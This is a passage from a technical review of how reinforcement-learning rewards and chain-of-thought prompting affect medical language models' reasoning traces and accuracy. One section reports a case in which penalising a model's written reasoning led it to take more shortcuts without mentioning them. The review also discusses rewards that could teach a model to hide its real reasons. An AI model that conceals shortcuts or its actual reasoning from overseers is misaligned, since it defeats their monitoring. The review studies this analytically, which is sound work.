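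- **Length:** 1 for an output within a set limit, and less for a longer one.

For treatment, a guideline-supported option scores 1 if the model ranks it first, 0.63 if second and 0.5 if third. Suppose the guidelines support surgery and ablation (destroying the tumour with heat, for example), and the model ranks surgery first, a transplant second and ablation third. The ranking scores 1.5 out of a possible 1.63, or 0.92. The score measures agreement with the guidelines, not whether patients who follow the advice live longer.

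The survival reward depends on whether the patient has died. For a patient who died after t months, where t̂ is the forecast:

R = exp(−|t̂ − t| / τ_death)

For a patient still alive at the last follow-up, after t_c months:

R = exp(−max(0, t_c − t̂) / τ_censor)

The constants τ_death and τ_censor control how quickly the reward shrinks as the error grows. The formula for living patients handles censoring properly, because it penalises only forecasts that are already known to be too short.

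However, neither formula appears in the final sum. There, Cui and colleagues add the share of correct answers on whether the patient was alive at one, three and five years, where known, to a month-level term:

R_month = exp(−|m̂ − m| / 12)

Here m̂ is the forecast, and m is the survival time or, for a living patient, the length of follow-up. The table compares the two versions, with all constants set to 12 months.

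| Patient | Forecast | Separate formulas | Month-level term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died at 14 months | 15 months | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Died at 14 months | 60 months | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Alive at 30 months | 18 months | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Alive at 30 months | 30 months | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Alive at 30 months | 60 months | 1.00 | 0.08 |

For patients who died, both versions improve on OncoReason's reward, which scored a forecast of 15 months no higher than one of 60. For patients still alive when observation stopped, the month-level term gives its highest reward to a forecast of death on that day. The code may use the better formula, but a model trained on the final sum as printed would learn to forecast survival times that are too short.

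The process term is a real advance, because a trace that misstates the tumour's size or stage loses reward. But Cui and colleagues overstate its effect when they say that the model is therefore "rewarded for arriving at the right answer for the right reason", because the labels and the forecast are rewarded separately. A model could label everything correctly, base its forecast on something else and still get full marks. An invented order of treatments, like the one in OncoReason's printed traces, would not reduce the reward either, because past treatment is not among the nine items.

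Some of the labels are doubtful too. The registry fields that Cui and colleagues list don't include performance status (how well a patient manages daily life) or the Child–Pugh grade of liver function. Presumably the language model that wrote the records made these values up. Three clinicians rated 140 of the records as very plausible, with an average score of 4.81 out of 5. But an invented liver grade adds no information to the real fields unless the model had access to the patient's survival time when it wrote the record, in which case the grade leaks the outcome.

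HCC-STAR nevertheless did well on real records from 12 Chinese hospitals. Its C-index for survival, the share of comparable patient pairs it ranked in the right order, was 0.737. The usual staging systems scored 0.66 to 0.68, and general-purpose models such as GPT-5 scored 0.70 to 0.73. The C-index depends only on order, so a model could score well even if every survival time it predicted was too short. On 60 selected cases, judged against a specialist consensus, the model's first choice of treatment scored 79%, compared with 63% for residents and 67% for attending physicians.

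Three senior specialists also rated traces for those 60 cases without knowing which model had written them. They scored HCC-STAR above GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, by the widest margin on completeness. The process term rewards six of the eight items on their completeness checklist, such as liver function and invasion of blood vessels. Cui and colleagues point out this overlap and credit the reward for the result. That is plausible, but the overlap also makes the completeness score weak evidence of any improvement beyond what the reward targeted. The specialists did not rate the model's traces from before reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how much that stage changed them.

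### A learned model of clinical quality

In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a second model to grade the whole trace. Their method, ClinMPO, starts from a rubric that five psychiatry experts wrote. Five items cover clinical content: the cause of the illness, symptoms, examination findings, alternative diagnoses and treatment. Each is scored 0 or 2. Clarity and organisation are each scored −1 or +1, so the total ranges from −2 to 12.

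The grader, ClinRM, is a version of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. To build its training data, Lin and colleagues collected 4,474 psychiatry articles published since 2020, including guidelines, trials and case reports. GPT-5 extracted the main findings and turned them into multiple-choice questions with answers and explanations. The researchers then added variants of the responses aimed at particular rubric items, with a score for each item, which produced 18,569 examples. Experts checked 1,857 of them and judged 83% acceptable.

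During reinforcement learning, ClinRM receives the question, the options, the correct answer and a trace with its chosen option. It scores the trace on each item, and the total is the reward. Knowing the correct answer should help it spot errors, but the reward has no separate term for choosing the right option.

The experiment compares the rewards fairly cleanly. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models of four sizes on 7,112 psychiatry questions, then trained them further on the same questions with GRPO. The reward was either ClinRM's score or a simple reward for choosing the correct option. They tested the models on 1,737 other questions, chosen so that fewer than nine of 13 language models had answered each one correctly.

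| Model size (parameters) | Starting model | Fine-tuned | GRPO, correct option | ClinMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 24.06% | 23.49% | 23.83% | 24.29% |
| 1.7 billion | 24.81% | 26.19% | 25.85% | 26.83% |
| 4 billion | 24.76% | 28.09% | 28.61% | 30.40% |
| 8 billion | 28.27% | 30.69% | 31.03% | 32.35% |

ClinMPO came first at every model size, which is some evidence for its reward. But the scores are low, given that guessing would get 25% on four-option questions, and the margins over the simple reward are small. Lin and colleagues tested the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models against their starting versions and found that both gains are unlikely to be chance. They report no such test against the simple reward, and the largest model's lead of 23 questions could easily be luck.

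Three clinicians then compared traces from the 8-billion-parameter ClinMPO model and its starting version on 521 randomly chosen test questions. They did not know which model had written which trace, but they did see the correct answer. Clinical error burden, their combined score for the five content items, was lower for the ClinMPO model on 48.94% of questions, the same on 28.79% and higher on 22.27%. Clarity improved on 63.92% of questions and organisation on 44.72%, and each got worse on fewer than 3%.

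These ratings are good evidence that the whole training process improved the traces by the clinicians' standards. They can't show that ClinRM was responsible, because the clinicians did not rate the fine-tuned model or the one with the simple reward. The content scores also changed with the correctness of the answers. On a scale of 0 to 10, they rose by an average of 2.18 where training had corrected a wrong answer and fell by 1.88 where it had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They still rose by 0.42 where the answer was wrong both before and after training, so the improvement did not come entirely from getting more answers right.

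Lin and colleagues used the same 521 pairs to check ClinRM against the clinicians. Among pairs that neither rated as a tie, they agreed on clarity in all 152 and on organisation in 70 of 72. ClinRM was least reliable on clinical content, which matters most to patients. There it agreed with the clinicians in 147 of 205 pairs, or 71.7%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The weights only partly correct for this. Clinical content is worth up to ten points in total, but correcting one clinical item adds two points, the same as raising clarity from −1 to +1. A model that can't work out the right treatment can therefore gain the same two points by writing more clearly.

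### When the reward depends on the trace

The model predicts Mrs Lind's death from her long drug list. Suppose it writes two traces with the same correct forecast, one that mentions the drug list and one that cites her metastases. A reward for correctness alone gives both the same score, so training favours neither.

If the reward also includes a score for clinical quality, with 4 points for the trace about drugs and 10 for the one about metastases, the average score is 7 and the standard deviation is 3, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Training then makes the trace about metastases more likely and discourages the trace about drugs, which was the faithful one. The forecast can still depend on the drug list, because the reward includes no check on how the model reached it.

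ClinMPO's rubric could have a milder effect of this kind, though in one example the clearer trace came with a better answer. The test question concerns a therapist who feels hostile towards a client because she reminds him of the wife he is divorcing. The starting model wavered between two wrong options, wrote that it was "a bit torn", and overlooked the correct option of consulting another psychologist. The ClinMPO model chose the consultation and explained why.

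But the rubric deducts points for repeated reconsideration whether or not the answer is right. Where training had replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the clinicians still rated the new traces higher, by 0.38 for clarity and 0.25 for organisation. The trained model got about two-thirds of the test questions wrong, so a doctor would often have been better off seeing some hesitation. Hesitant wording is not always a reliable sign of uncertainty, but a reward that discourages it even when the answer is wrong could remove a useful warning. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that traces do not directly measure a model's computation, and call for experiments to test how faithful the traces are.

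"Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (Google, October 2026) describes a case in which pressure on the trace did hide shortcuts. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

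These figures show that bad reasoning can disappear from the traces while the model goes on using it. A medical team that sees fewer doubtful reasons after training therefore can't assume that the model relies on them less. But this was a general-purpose model, and the penalty was for shortcuts rather than poor clinical reasoning, so the figures don't show how often a medical model would conceal the basis of a forecast. They also don't show that every reward for the text of a trace leads to concealment.

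The risk that a model learns to hide its reasons seems greatest with a reward like ClinRM's, which lowers the score for reasoning that clinicians would dislike. HCC-STAR's process term carries less risk because it rewards stating facts that someone can check against the record and gives no reward for leaving them out. Liu and colleagues rewarded only the answer and the layout, which does not directly push the model to hide its reasons but also does not correct a false step in a trace that ends in the right answer.

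## Answers with and without written reasoning

None of these rewards shows whether a model needs its trace to get the answer right. A simple test is to give the same model the same cases twice, asking once for the answer alone (direct answering) and once for step-by-step reasoning followed by the answer (chain-of-thought prompting). Suppose a model forecasts two-year survival for 1,000 patients like Mrs Lind, and gets 700 right with direct answering and 730 with chain-of-thought prompting. Asking for reasoning then raised its accuracy by three percentage points.

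The model and the patients are the same under both prompts, so neither can explain the difference in accuracy. But when the model writes out its reasoning, its output also gets longer, and the scoring software has to find the answer in more text. The comparison measures the combined effect of these changes on accuracy.

Comparing a model's answers with and without written reasoning can't show whether the reasoning is sound or faithful, because a model that relies on Mrs Lind's long drug list might make the same forecast either way. Testing for faithfulness requires experiments that alter the case or the trace, such as those in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026).

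### Early results on exam questions

Most early medical studies of chain-of-thought prompting used exam questions. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, took diagnosis questions from US licensing exams and removed the answer options, so models had to name the illness. On 518 questions, GPT-3.5 got 31% right when answering directly and 46% with chain-of-thought prompting. The gap probably overstates the benefit of written reasoning, because the chain-of-thought prompt also included two worked examples and the researchers used self-consistency, which means sampling several traces and keeping the most common answer.

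Savage and colleagues also wrote four prompts that imitate how doctors reason. For example, one asked the model to list possible diagnoses and narrow them down, and another asked it to update a probability with each finding. GPT-4 scored 76% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and between 72% and 78% with the four clinical prompts, differences that could all be due to chance. They concluded that GPT-4 can imitate clinical reasoning "without sacrificing diagnostic accuracy". This holds in comparison with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, but they did not test GPT-4 with direct answering, so the result doesn't show whether writing out the reasoning helped or harmed accuracy.

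Two physicians then checked 100 of GPT-4's rationales without seeing the questions. They found false logic or inaccuracies in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right answers. GPT-4 was right about 78% of the time with this prompt, so about half of the rationales with errors would accompany right answers, compared with nearly nine in ten of those without errors. An error in a rationale is therefore a useful warning that the answer may be wrong, even though GPT-4 may have been justifying its diagnoses after the fact, as Savage and colleagues acknowledge.

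### Ninety-five models on real clinical text

Exam questions are shorter and tidier than hospital notes. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared the two prompts on 87 tasks from *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The text comes from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. In some tasks, the model makes a diagnosis or predicts whether a patient will die. In others, it extracts drugs and doses, assigns billing codes, answers patients' questions or summarises notes.

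Each model's overall score is an average over the tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Tasks with fixed labels are scored by accuracy, extraction by F1, and free-text answers by overlap with a reference text. Models were told to answer in a set format with no explanation under the direct prompt, and to give a detailed analysis before the result under the chain-of-thought prompt. Of the 95 models, 82 (86.3%) scored lower with the chain-of-thought prompt than with the direct prompt.

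| Model | Type | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | General | 44.8 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 44.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | General | 44.2 | 40.7 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | Medical | 41.0 | 38.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | Medical | 40.8 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | General | 34.1 | 36.2 |
| Meditron-7B | Medical | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Medical training did little to prevent lower scores. Of the 19 medical models, 16 scored lower, and BioMistral-7B lost almost half its score. Baichuan-M2-32B and MedReason-8B gained 0.3 and 0.1 points. Meditron-7B's score was already low and did not change.

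Thirteen of the 97 models in the appendix improved, ten of them by less than a point. Seven of the 13 belong to the Qwen3 family, including Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which gained the most. Wu, Gu and colleagues report that 11 of 95 models improved, because the study's averages leave out two Phi-4 reasoning models that both gained a little.

Wu, Xie and colleagues also report that scores fall more for weaker models. They sorted the models into five tiers by their direct-answering scores and found an average relative loss of 5.82% in the top tier and 9.86% in the bottom one. A straight line fits the tier averages almost perfectly (R² = 0.973), but there are only five of them, and individual models vary widely. Qwen3-32B, in the top tier, lost 16%, while one version of Qwen3-0.6B, in the bottom tier, gained 9%.

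The pattern also depends on measuring the loss as a percentage. In points, the average loss in the table is about 2.4 in the top tier and 1.9 in the bottom tier. Weak models lose a larger share of their scores mainly because their scores are low. The results therefore don't show that chain-of-thought prompting becomes harmless as models improve.

### Trace length and medical concepts

To look for causes, Wu, Xie and colleagues counted the words in each trace from four models: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and the medical model MeLLaMA-70B. For each model and task, they sorted the cases by trace length and split them into ten equal groups, or deciles. They then compared the two prompts on the cases in each decile d:

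Δ(d) = (S_CoT(d) − S_direct(d)) / S_direct(d)

S_CoT is the score with chain-of-thought prompting, and S_direct is the score with direct answering. The loss grew with length, from roughly 5% to 15% for GPT-4o and from 5% to 22% for MeLLaMA-70B.

Models write more about hard cases, and using the same cases for both prompts only partly corrects for this. The model set the length of its own reasoning, and it may have written most where the evidence was confusing or where it had already made a mistake. A case can also be easy to answer from a familiar pattern but hard to explain in steps. Direct-answering scores also fell somewhat in the longer deciles, which inflates the percentage losses there, since a four-point drop is 8% of a score of 50 but 13% of a score of 30.

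The association reverses when different models are compared. Wu, Gu and colleagues found that, among large models released since the start of 2025, those that wrote more under chain-of-thought prompting scored higher on English classification tasks. Models that write long traces may just be better models. To find out whether length itself does harm, researchers would have to control it, for example by having one model write both short and long traces for the same randomly chosen cases.

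The other analysis asked whether traces stay close to the record. Software called cTAKES found the medical concepts in each text and gave synonyms the same code. If C_x is the set of concepts in the input and C_r the set in the trace, the two measures are:

Overlap = |C_r ∩ C_x| / |C_r ∪ C_x|

Coverage = |C_r ∩ C_x| / |C_x|

Overlap and coverage have the same numerator, the number of concepts that appear in both the record and the trace. Suppose Mrs Lind's record contains eight concepts and the trace mentions five, four of them from the record. The two texts together contain nine different concepts, so overlap is 4/9, or 0.44, and coverage is 4/8, or 0.50. Adding concepts to the trace that are not in the record lowers overlap but leaves coverage unchanged.

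Scores rose with both measures, and the loss from chain-of-thought prompting shrank. Wu, Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning fails when it departs from the record. That is plausible, but short, clear notes are easier to cover fully and probably easier to answer questions about. The measures also count a concept as covered even when the trace gets it wrong. In OncoReason's printed example, the statement that a patient had no radiation would count as covering the radiation in her record. A model could reach full coverage by copying out the record before answering, and the analysis doesn't show that copying would improve its answers.

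### Possible reasons for the losses

The type of task may partly explain why chain-of-thought prompting brought no general gain. According to *Post-Reasoning* (2026), extra reasoning generally helps with arithmetic, logic and algorithms, but does little for simple factual retrieval and can even harm it. Finding a drug name in a note is closer to retrieval than to algebra. However, this doesn't explain why so many models got worse.

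Prompt wording can also greatly affect accuracy. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that telling the small model Phi-3 Mini to answer as a practising physician cut its accuracy on licensing questions from 48.0% to 26.5%. Wu, Xie and colleagues did not optimise their prompts, but they tried five pairs of wordings on four models. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 1.2 to 3.4 points lower in all 20 comparisons. A poor choice of wording is therefore unlikely to explain the result for those four models, although a prompt tailored to each task might have done better.

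*Med-HEAL* (2026) shows that a gain can also mislead readers about whether written reasoning helped. A DeepSeek model's score on questions about discharge summaries rose from 76.9% to 78.3% with a "conclusion-first" prompt, which asks for the answer before the reasoning. Reasoning written after the answer can't have improved it, so the gain must come from something else in the prompt or from chance.

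Extracting the answer from the model's output is a more serious problem. If an output breaks the required format, BRIDGE assigns it a random label when the task has fixed labels and otherwise counts it as blank. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on a task with four labels. If asking for reasoning makes another 5% of its replies unreadable, its score falls by about 2.75 points, even if its judgement is as good as before. That is slightly more than the average loss across the 95 models.

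Another result from BRIDGE suggests that format matters. Adding five worked examples to the direct prompt helped 91 of the 95 models and raised Gemini-1.5-Pro's score from 43.8 to 55.5. The examples show what a task requires as well as how to lay out the answer, so format probably explains only part of the benefit.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma-4B on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Its accuracy fell from 47.6% with direct answering to 41.9% with chain-of-thought prompting, which corrected 512 wrong answers but made 750 right ones wrong. They attribute the drop to overthinking, and one trace seems to fit that explanation. It identifies colchicine as a treatment for acute gout, digresses into side effects, and ends with allopurinol.

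However, the researchers stopped every output after 256 tokens and took the first valid letter as the answer. In one printed example, an infant has a white patch in the mouth, and the right answer is D, candidiasis (thrush). The trace goes through the options in order. It includes a statement that option A, tuberculosis, is rare in children, and it is cut off partway through option B. The software recorded A as the answer.

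Sadanandan and Behzadan reply that fewer than 2.5% of outputs were unreadable, but this one would not count as unreadable because the software found a letter in it. The share of A answers also rose from 45.9% to 52.3% with chain-of-thought prompting, although A was correct for only 32.2% of the questions. The model already favoured A when it answered directly, so extraction errors may explain only part of the rise. A longer limit and a marked final answer would have shown how much of the loss was real.

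### Models that reason under both prompts

"Direct answering" is an ambiguous label for newer models, many of which have a built-in thinking mode that writes a separate block of reasoning before the reply. DeepSeek-R1 does this by default. Given a direct prompt with an instruction not to explain, such a model still reasons first. Given the chain-of-thought prompt, it also writes a second explanation in the reply.

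The 95-model table includes eight Qwen3 models tested with this mode both on and off. These are the scores for three of them:

| Model | Thinking off, direct | Thinking off, chain of thought | Thinking on, direct | Thinking on, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |

Turning thinking on with the direct prompt raised the scores of all eight models by about two to six points. The title of the study is therefore too broad. Written reasoning helped these models on clinical text when they used the mode their developers had trained, but an extra request for visible steps usually made them worse. Training may have taught them to use the thinking block well. It may also help that the block separates the reasoning from the reply, which keeps the answer easy to find. The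 table can't show which matters more.

Turning off a model's thinking mode doesn't guarantee a direct answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of getting direct answers to general reasoning questions. One was to ask for only the answer, and the other was to force it by starting the model's reply and stopping it after 16 tokens. With its thinking mode off, the commercial model Qwen4-Max still gave long replies to 79% of the mathematics questions when asked for only the answer. Chain-of-thought prompting gained 2.7 points over the requested answers and 16.0 over the forced ones.

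If w is the share of requested answers that run long, Ariel and colleagues estimate that:

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The clinical study also asked models for direct answers, so it may have understated the benefits of reasoning in the same way. But under this formula, hidden reasoning can shrink a gain but not turn it into a loss, so the losses in most of the 95 models still need another explanation.

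### Newer models and forecasts

Most comparisons from 2026 switch a model's thinking mode on and off instead of changing the prompt, and the results depend on the task. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), thinking made Qwen models only slightly more accurate on medical exam questions. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes separate thinking and non-thinking versions of a medical model. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult simulated health conversations, the thinking version scored 9.61 points higher than the non-thinking version, while the gap was 0.85 points for the general model they started from. Medical training thus widened the gap on this benchmark, but on four multiple-choice tests it helped the non-thinking version more.

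Most models did worse with thinking on when they had to decide how long to keep gathering evidence before naming a diagnosis. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tested seven models on this task. With thinking on, they committed to a diagnosis too early in 94.1% to 99.7% of cases, and accuracy fell for six of them. Accuracy for the seventh, Qwen3-8B, rose only from 10.9% to 11.3%.

In *GLoC-EHR*, Shin and Kim (2026) asked models to predict death in hospital, a stay of more than seven days, and readmission within 30 days. They report AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so guessing would score 0.5. Chain-of-thought prompting substantially lowered the average AUROC across the three outcomes, from 0.664 to 0.567 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 0.646 to 0.530 for Qwen3-1.7B. For readmission, both models were close to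 guessing even without reasoning.

One possible cause is that arguing for an answer makes a model overconfident in it. If the model gives nearly every patient a risk close to 0% or 100%, it can no longer rank them well. Shin and Kim saw this in their own model after fine-tuning it on traces from a teacher model that was given each patient's outcome, as DeepSeek-R1 was in OncoReason. Its AUROC was 0.658, and 99.8% of its probabilities were below 2% or above 98%. Traces written with hindsight could produce this pattern by teaching a model that the evidence always points one way.

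Further training with GRPO cut the share of extreme probabilities to 31% and raised AUROC to 0.866, leaving it only slightly below the 0.873 of a version trained to answer directly. The gap was larger on a measure that is more sensitive to false alarms when an outcome is rare, where the reasoning version scored 0.482 and the direct version 0.524. A conventional model built from decision trees, which only counted the codes in each record, had an AUROC of 0.864.

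## Why some biomedical models give no valid reasoning

Comparing answers with and without written reasoning only works if the model writes reasoning when asked and then gives an answer. Several biomedical models often fail to do one or the other. A trace is valid if it is written in full and followed by an answer that software can read.

Suppose a model has to reason about Mrs Lind and then choose between A, that she will die within two years, and B, that she will survive. At least four things can go wrong:

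- **No readable answer:** the model discusses her metastases but never chooses A or B, or states its choice in a form that the scoring software misses.
- **Too short to contain reasoning:** the whole output is "The patient has lung cancer with spread to the brain and bones, so death within two years is likely. Answer: A."
- **Derailed:** the model repeats its instructions or produces some other standard text instead of discussing her.
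- **Facts left out:** a fluent trace describes lung cancer in general but never mentions that two courses of chemotherapy have failed.

### What the counts cover

In OncoReason, Hemadri and colleagues counted only missing predictions. The shares below are out of about 4,990 test patients.

| Model | Missing, direct answer | Missing, with trace | Share missing, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron | 28 | 1,911 | 38% |
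| OpenBioLLM | 0 | 1,854 | 37% |
| Med42 | 6 | 82 | 2% |
| Med42, fine-tuned | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| LLaMa3, fine-tuned | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The paper's abstract describes these as failures to produce "valid reasoning traces", but a count of missing predictions doesn't measure whether the reasoning was valid. The count would include a response with six sensible reasoning steps but no forecast, and would miss a response with a forecast but no reasoning.

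*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, a different study, also found very short traces. Xu, Gao and colleagues asked 14 models to reason step by step through medical multiple-choice questions. BioMistral-7B and OpenBioLLM-8B wrote about 21 words on average, the length of the example above, while the other models whose traces they could measure wrote about 160. The researchers also planned to delete one step from each trace, which requires at least two steps. They could never do this for BioMistral or OpenBioLLM, so their software evidently found no more than one step in any trace from these models.

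These short traces still ended in answers, and at most 3% of the outputs in the study were unreadable. OpenBioLLM got 50% of the questions right, compared with 51% for Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote far more. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference in length.

Meditron-7B had a different problem, which Xu and colleagues call template derailment. Its accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting was 24%, no better than guessing and 15.4 points lower than with direct answering. Xu and colleagues do not describe the derailed text, but other studies give examples of such failures. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), which tested whether models could list patients' medications from structured health records, BioMistral-7B sometimes continued the instructions word for word. In *MedEval* (2023), BioMed LM had to make a prediction for every disease on a list but only repeated the disease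 codes.

The main evidence on omitted facts comes from Wu, Xie and colleagues. After comparing 95 models, they had OpenAI's o3 grade traces from four of them on three tasks based on hospital records, one on predicting death and two on diagnosis. They gave o3 the record, the correct answer and the model's output, and had it mark three kinds of error.

| Share of traces with | Me-LLaMA-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
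|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported or false claims | 27.5% | 25.4% | 23.1% | 7.7% |
| Omitted facts | 87.8% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Incomplete reasoning or output | 96.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Me-LLaMA, the only medical model of the four, made false claims about as often as Llama-3.3-70B but had much higher rates of omissions and incomplete traces. A clinical expert checked a random sample of 200 judgements and found that 97.83% of the omissions and all the incomplete traces the judge flagged were real. The 97.83% figure would fit 45 correct flags out of 46, nearly all of which would have been for Me-LLaMA, so its high rates are probably about right. The check is weaker evidence of how many omissions the judge missed in the other models.

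At least 84.6% of Me-LLaMA's traces must have had both errors, since the two rates, 87.8% and 96.8%, add up to 184.6%. This overlap is expected because a trace that stops early will also leave out facts. But the judge's broad definition of "incomplete" covers text that breaks off mid-sentence, a missing part of the required format, and reasoning with too many gaps to support its conclusion. Some of these traces may therefore have looked finished to a casual reader, and the figures don't show how many.

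Finished traces that omit facts are easier to isolate in the general-purpose models. At least 2.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's traces left out something important without being marked incomplete. By this judge's standard, the problem is uncommon in a capable model.

### Architecture and context length

Hemadri and colleagues attribute the failures in OncoReason to "architectural constraints such as limited context length and poor support for structured reasoning". A model's architecture is the design of its network, including the number and arrangement of its layers. Its context length is the amount of text it can handle at once, counting both prompt and output.

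Their own results make this explanation unlikely. Med42 missed 82 predictions before fine-tuning and none afterwards. Fine-tuning doesn't change the architecture, so the architecture was evidently capable of the task. OpenBioLLM and Med42 are also based on Llama 3, the same family as the LLaMa3-8B model that had no failures after Hemadri and colleagues trained it. If the Llama 3 architecture were the obstacle, Med42 should have failed about as often as OpenBioLLM, which missed more than 20 times as many predictions.

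The task is also short. In the printed example, the prompt and a full trace total fewer than 500 words. Hemadri and colleagues limited their training sequences to 1,024 tokens, and their models still learned to produce a forecast for every patient.

The case is a little weaker for Meditron, which starts from the older Llama 2. OncoReason doesn't give Meditron's size or maximum output length. If context length caused the failures, they should be concentrated among patients with long summaries, which would be easy to check from the existing outputs.

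*Serialisation Strategy Matters* compares a more closely matched pair, BioMistral-7B and Mistral-7B, which have the same architecture and number of parameters. When asked for medication lists, Mistral-7B reached an F1 of 0.91 with the records in one of four layouts. BioMistral scored zero for all 200 patients in all four layouts. Its failure must come from its further training or from how the researchers ran it.

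If the architecture isn't the cause, several explanations remain, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Training on short answers | Very short traces on all kinds of task, whatever the prompt |
| Lost instruction-following | Worse results than the original model on tasks with a set format, and recovery when someone restores the original model's abilities |
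| Wrong prompt format | Large changes in results when only the wording or layout of the prompt changes |
| Truncation | Outputs that stop mid-sentence, and fewer failures with a higher length limit |
| Strict parsing | Usable answers among the outputs that the software marked as missing |

### The effects of medical training

Xu and colleagues' results are fairly consistent with training on short answers as the cause. They also gave BioMistral and OpenBioLLM school mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions, using two prompts, and the traces were still too short. The short traces therefore seem to result from the models themselves rather than from medical questions or a particular prompt.

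It is less clear where the habit came from. According to *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, BioMistral's further training used articles from PubMed Central, which are long. OpenBioLLM is harder to assess because its developers released it with a model card while the technical report was still in preparation. Wu, Xie and colleagues offer a related explanation for Me-LLaMA, that it had mostly learned to answer medical questions and had little practice in organising the facts of a hospital record. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training the model on records.

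More broadly, medical training may make a model forget how to follow instructions, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training on new text changes the parameters that stored the earlier skill, and the new text may not require that skill. BioMistral started from a version of Mistral that could follow instructions. But on the medication task, between 113 and 140 of its 200 outputs were garbled, depending on the layout of the records, and none contained a list that software could read.

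However, BioMistral did much better in *Toward Relieving Clinician Burden by Automatically Generating Progress Notes* (2024), where 25 of the 30 hospital notes it wrote had an appropriate format. A larger model, Mixtral, did worse on format. BioMistral's answers in Xu and colleagues' study were also nearly always readable, so it can't have completely lost the ability to follow a format. Garbled text can also come from a faulty installation or unsuitable settings, and the total failure on 200 patients makes it harder to tell whether the cause was something like forgetting or an ordinary technical fault.

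*Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) offers more direct evidence. The study merged a clinical model, GatorTronLlama, with the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by interpolating between their parameters. In the simplest version of this method, each parameter of the merged model is a weighted average:

w_merged = α · w_clinical + (1 − α) · w_general

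Here α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the clinical model. The merged models kept their clinical skills and recovered much of the ability to follow instructions. Averaging parameters requires two networks with the same architecture, so the recovery can't have come from a better architecture.

The results from BRIDGE, the benchmark behind the 95-model comparison, are consistent with this. With direct answering, Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical scored 20.2, compared with 29.0 for the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised OpenBioLLM-8B's score from 14.2 to 33.1 and Meditron-70B's from 15.7 to 32.1, so these models could evidently do more than their direct answers showed. Wu, Gu and colleagues suggest that examples help most when a medical model has learned from a narrow range of instructions.

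Meditron-7B's developers never trained it to follow instructions, so it can't have forgotten how. Hariprasad (2026) explains in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* that they continued Llama 2's training on medical abstracts and guidelines without adding any training on instructions. A model like this treats a prompt as text to continue, so it may be as likely to follow a question with another question as with an answer.

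If the Meditron in OncoReason was a similar version, this might also explain why it missed only 28 predictions when it answered directly. Completing a short form is close to continuing a text, but writing several paragraphs of reasoning and then returning to the form is much harder for a model that treats the instructions as ordinary text.

### Prompts, length limits and parsers

Models trained for conversation rely on special markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The markers differ between model families, and a model given the wrong ones may not reply to the message. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) documents how much the recommended formats vary between medical models. Some developers publish a full prompt, while others leave researchers to adapt the format of the original model.

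Hariprasad's results show how much wording alone can affect a model's accuracy. She asked Meditron-7B the same 200 licensing questions in five styles. It got 4% right with the original wording and between 26.5% and 30.5% with the other four. Across all five styles, 22.8% of its answers were unreadable. If almost all the answers to the original wording were unreadable, they would account for about 20 of those 22.8 percentage points.

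Overall, 99% of Meditron's answers to questions about research abstracts, which required "yes", "no" or "maybe", were unreadable, and no rewording fixed this. Hariprasad also stopped every output after ten tokens, so a reply that began by restating the question was cut off before reaching an answer. But the other four models had the same limit, and their share of unreadable answers never exceeded 10.5% on any of the three sets of questions. The limit may have made Meditron's failures worse, but it can't fully explain them.

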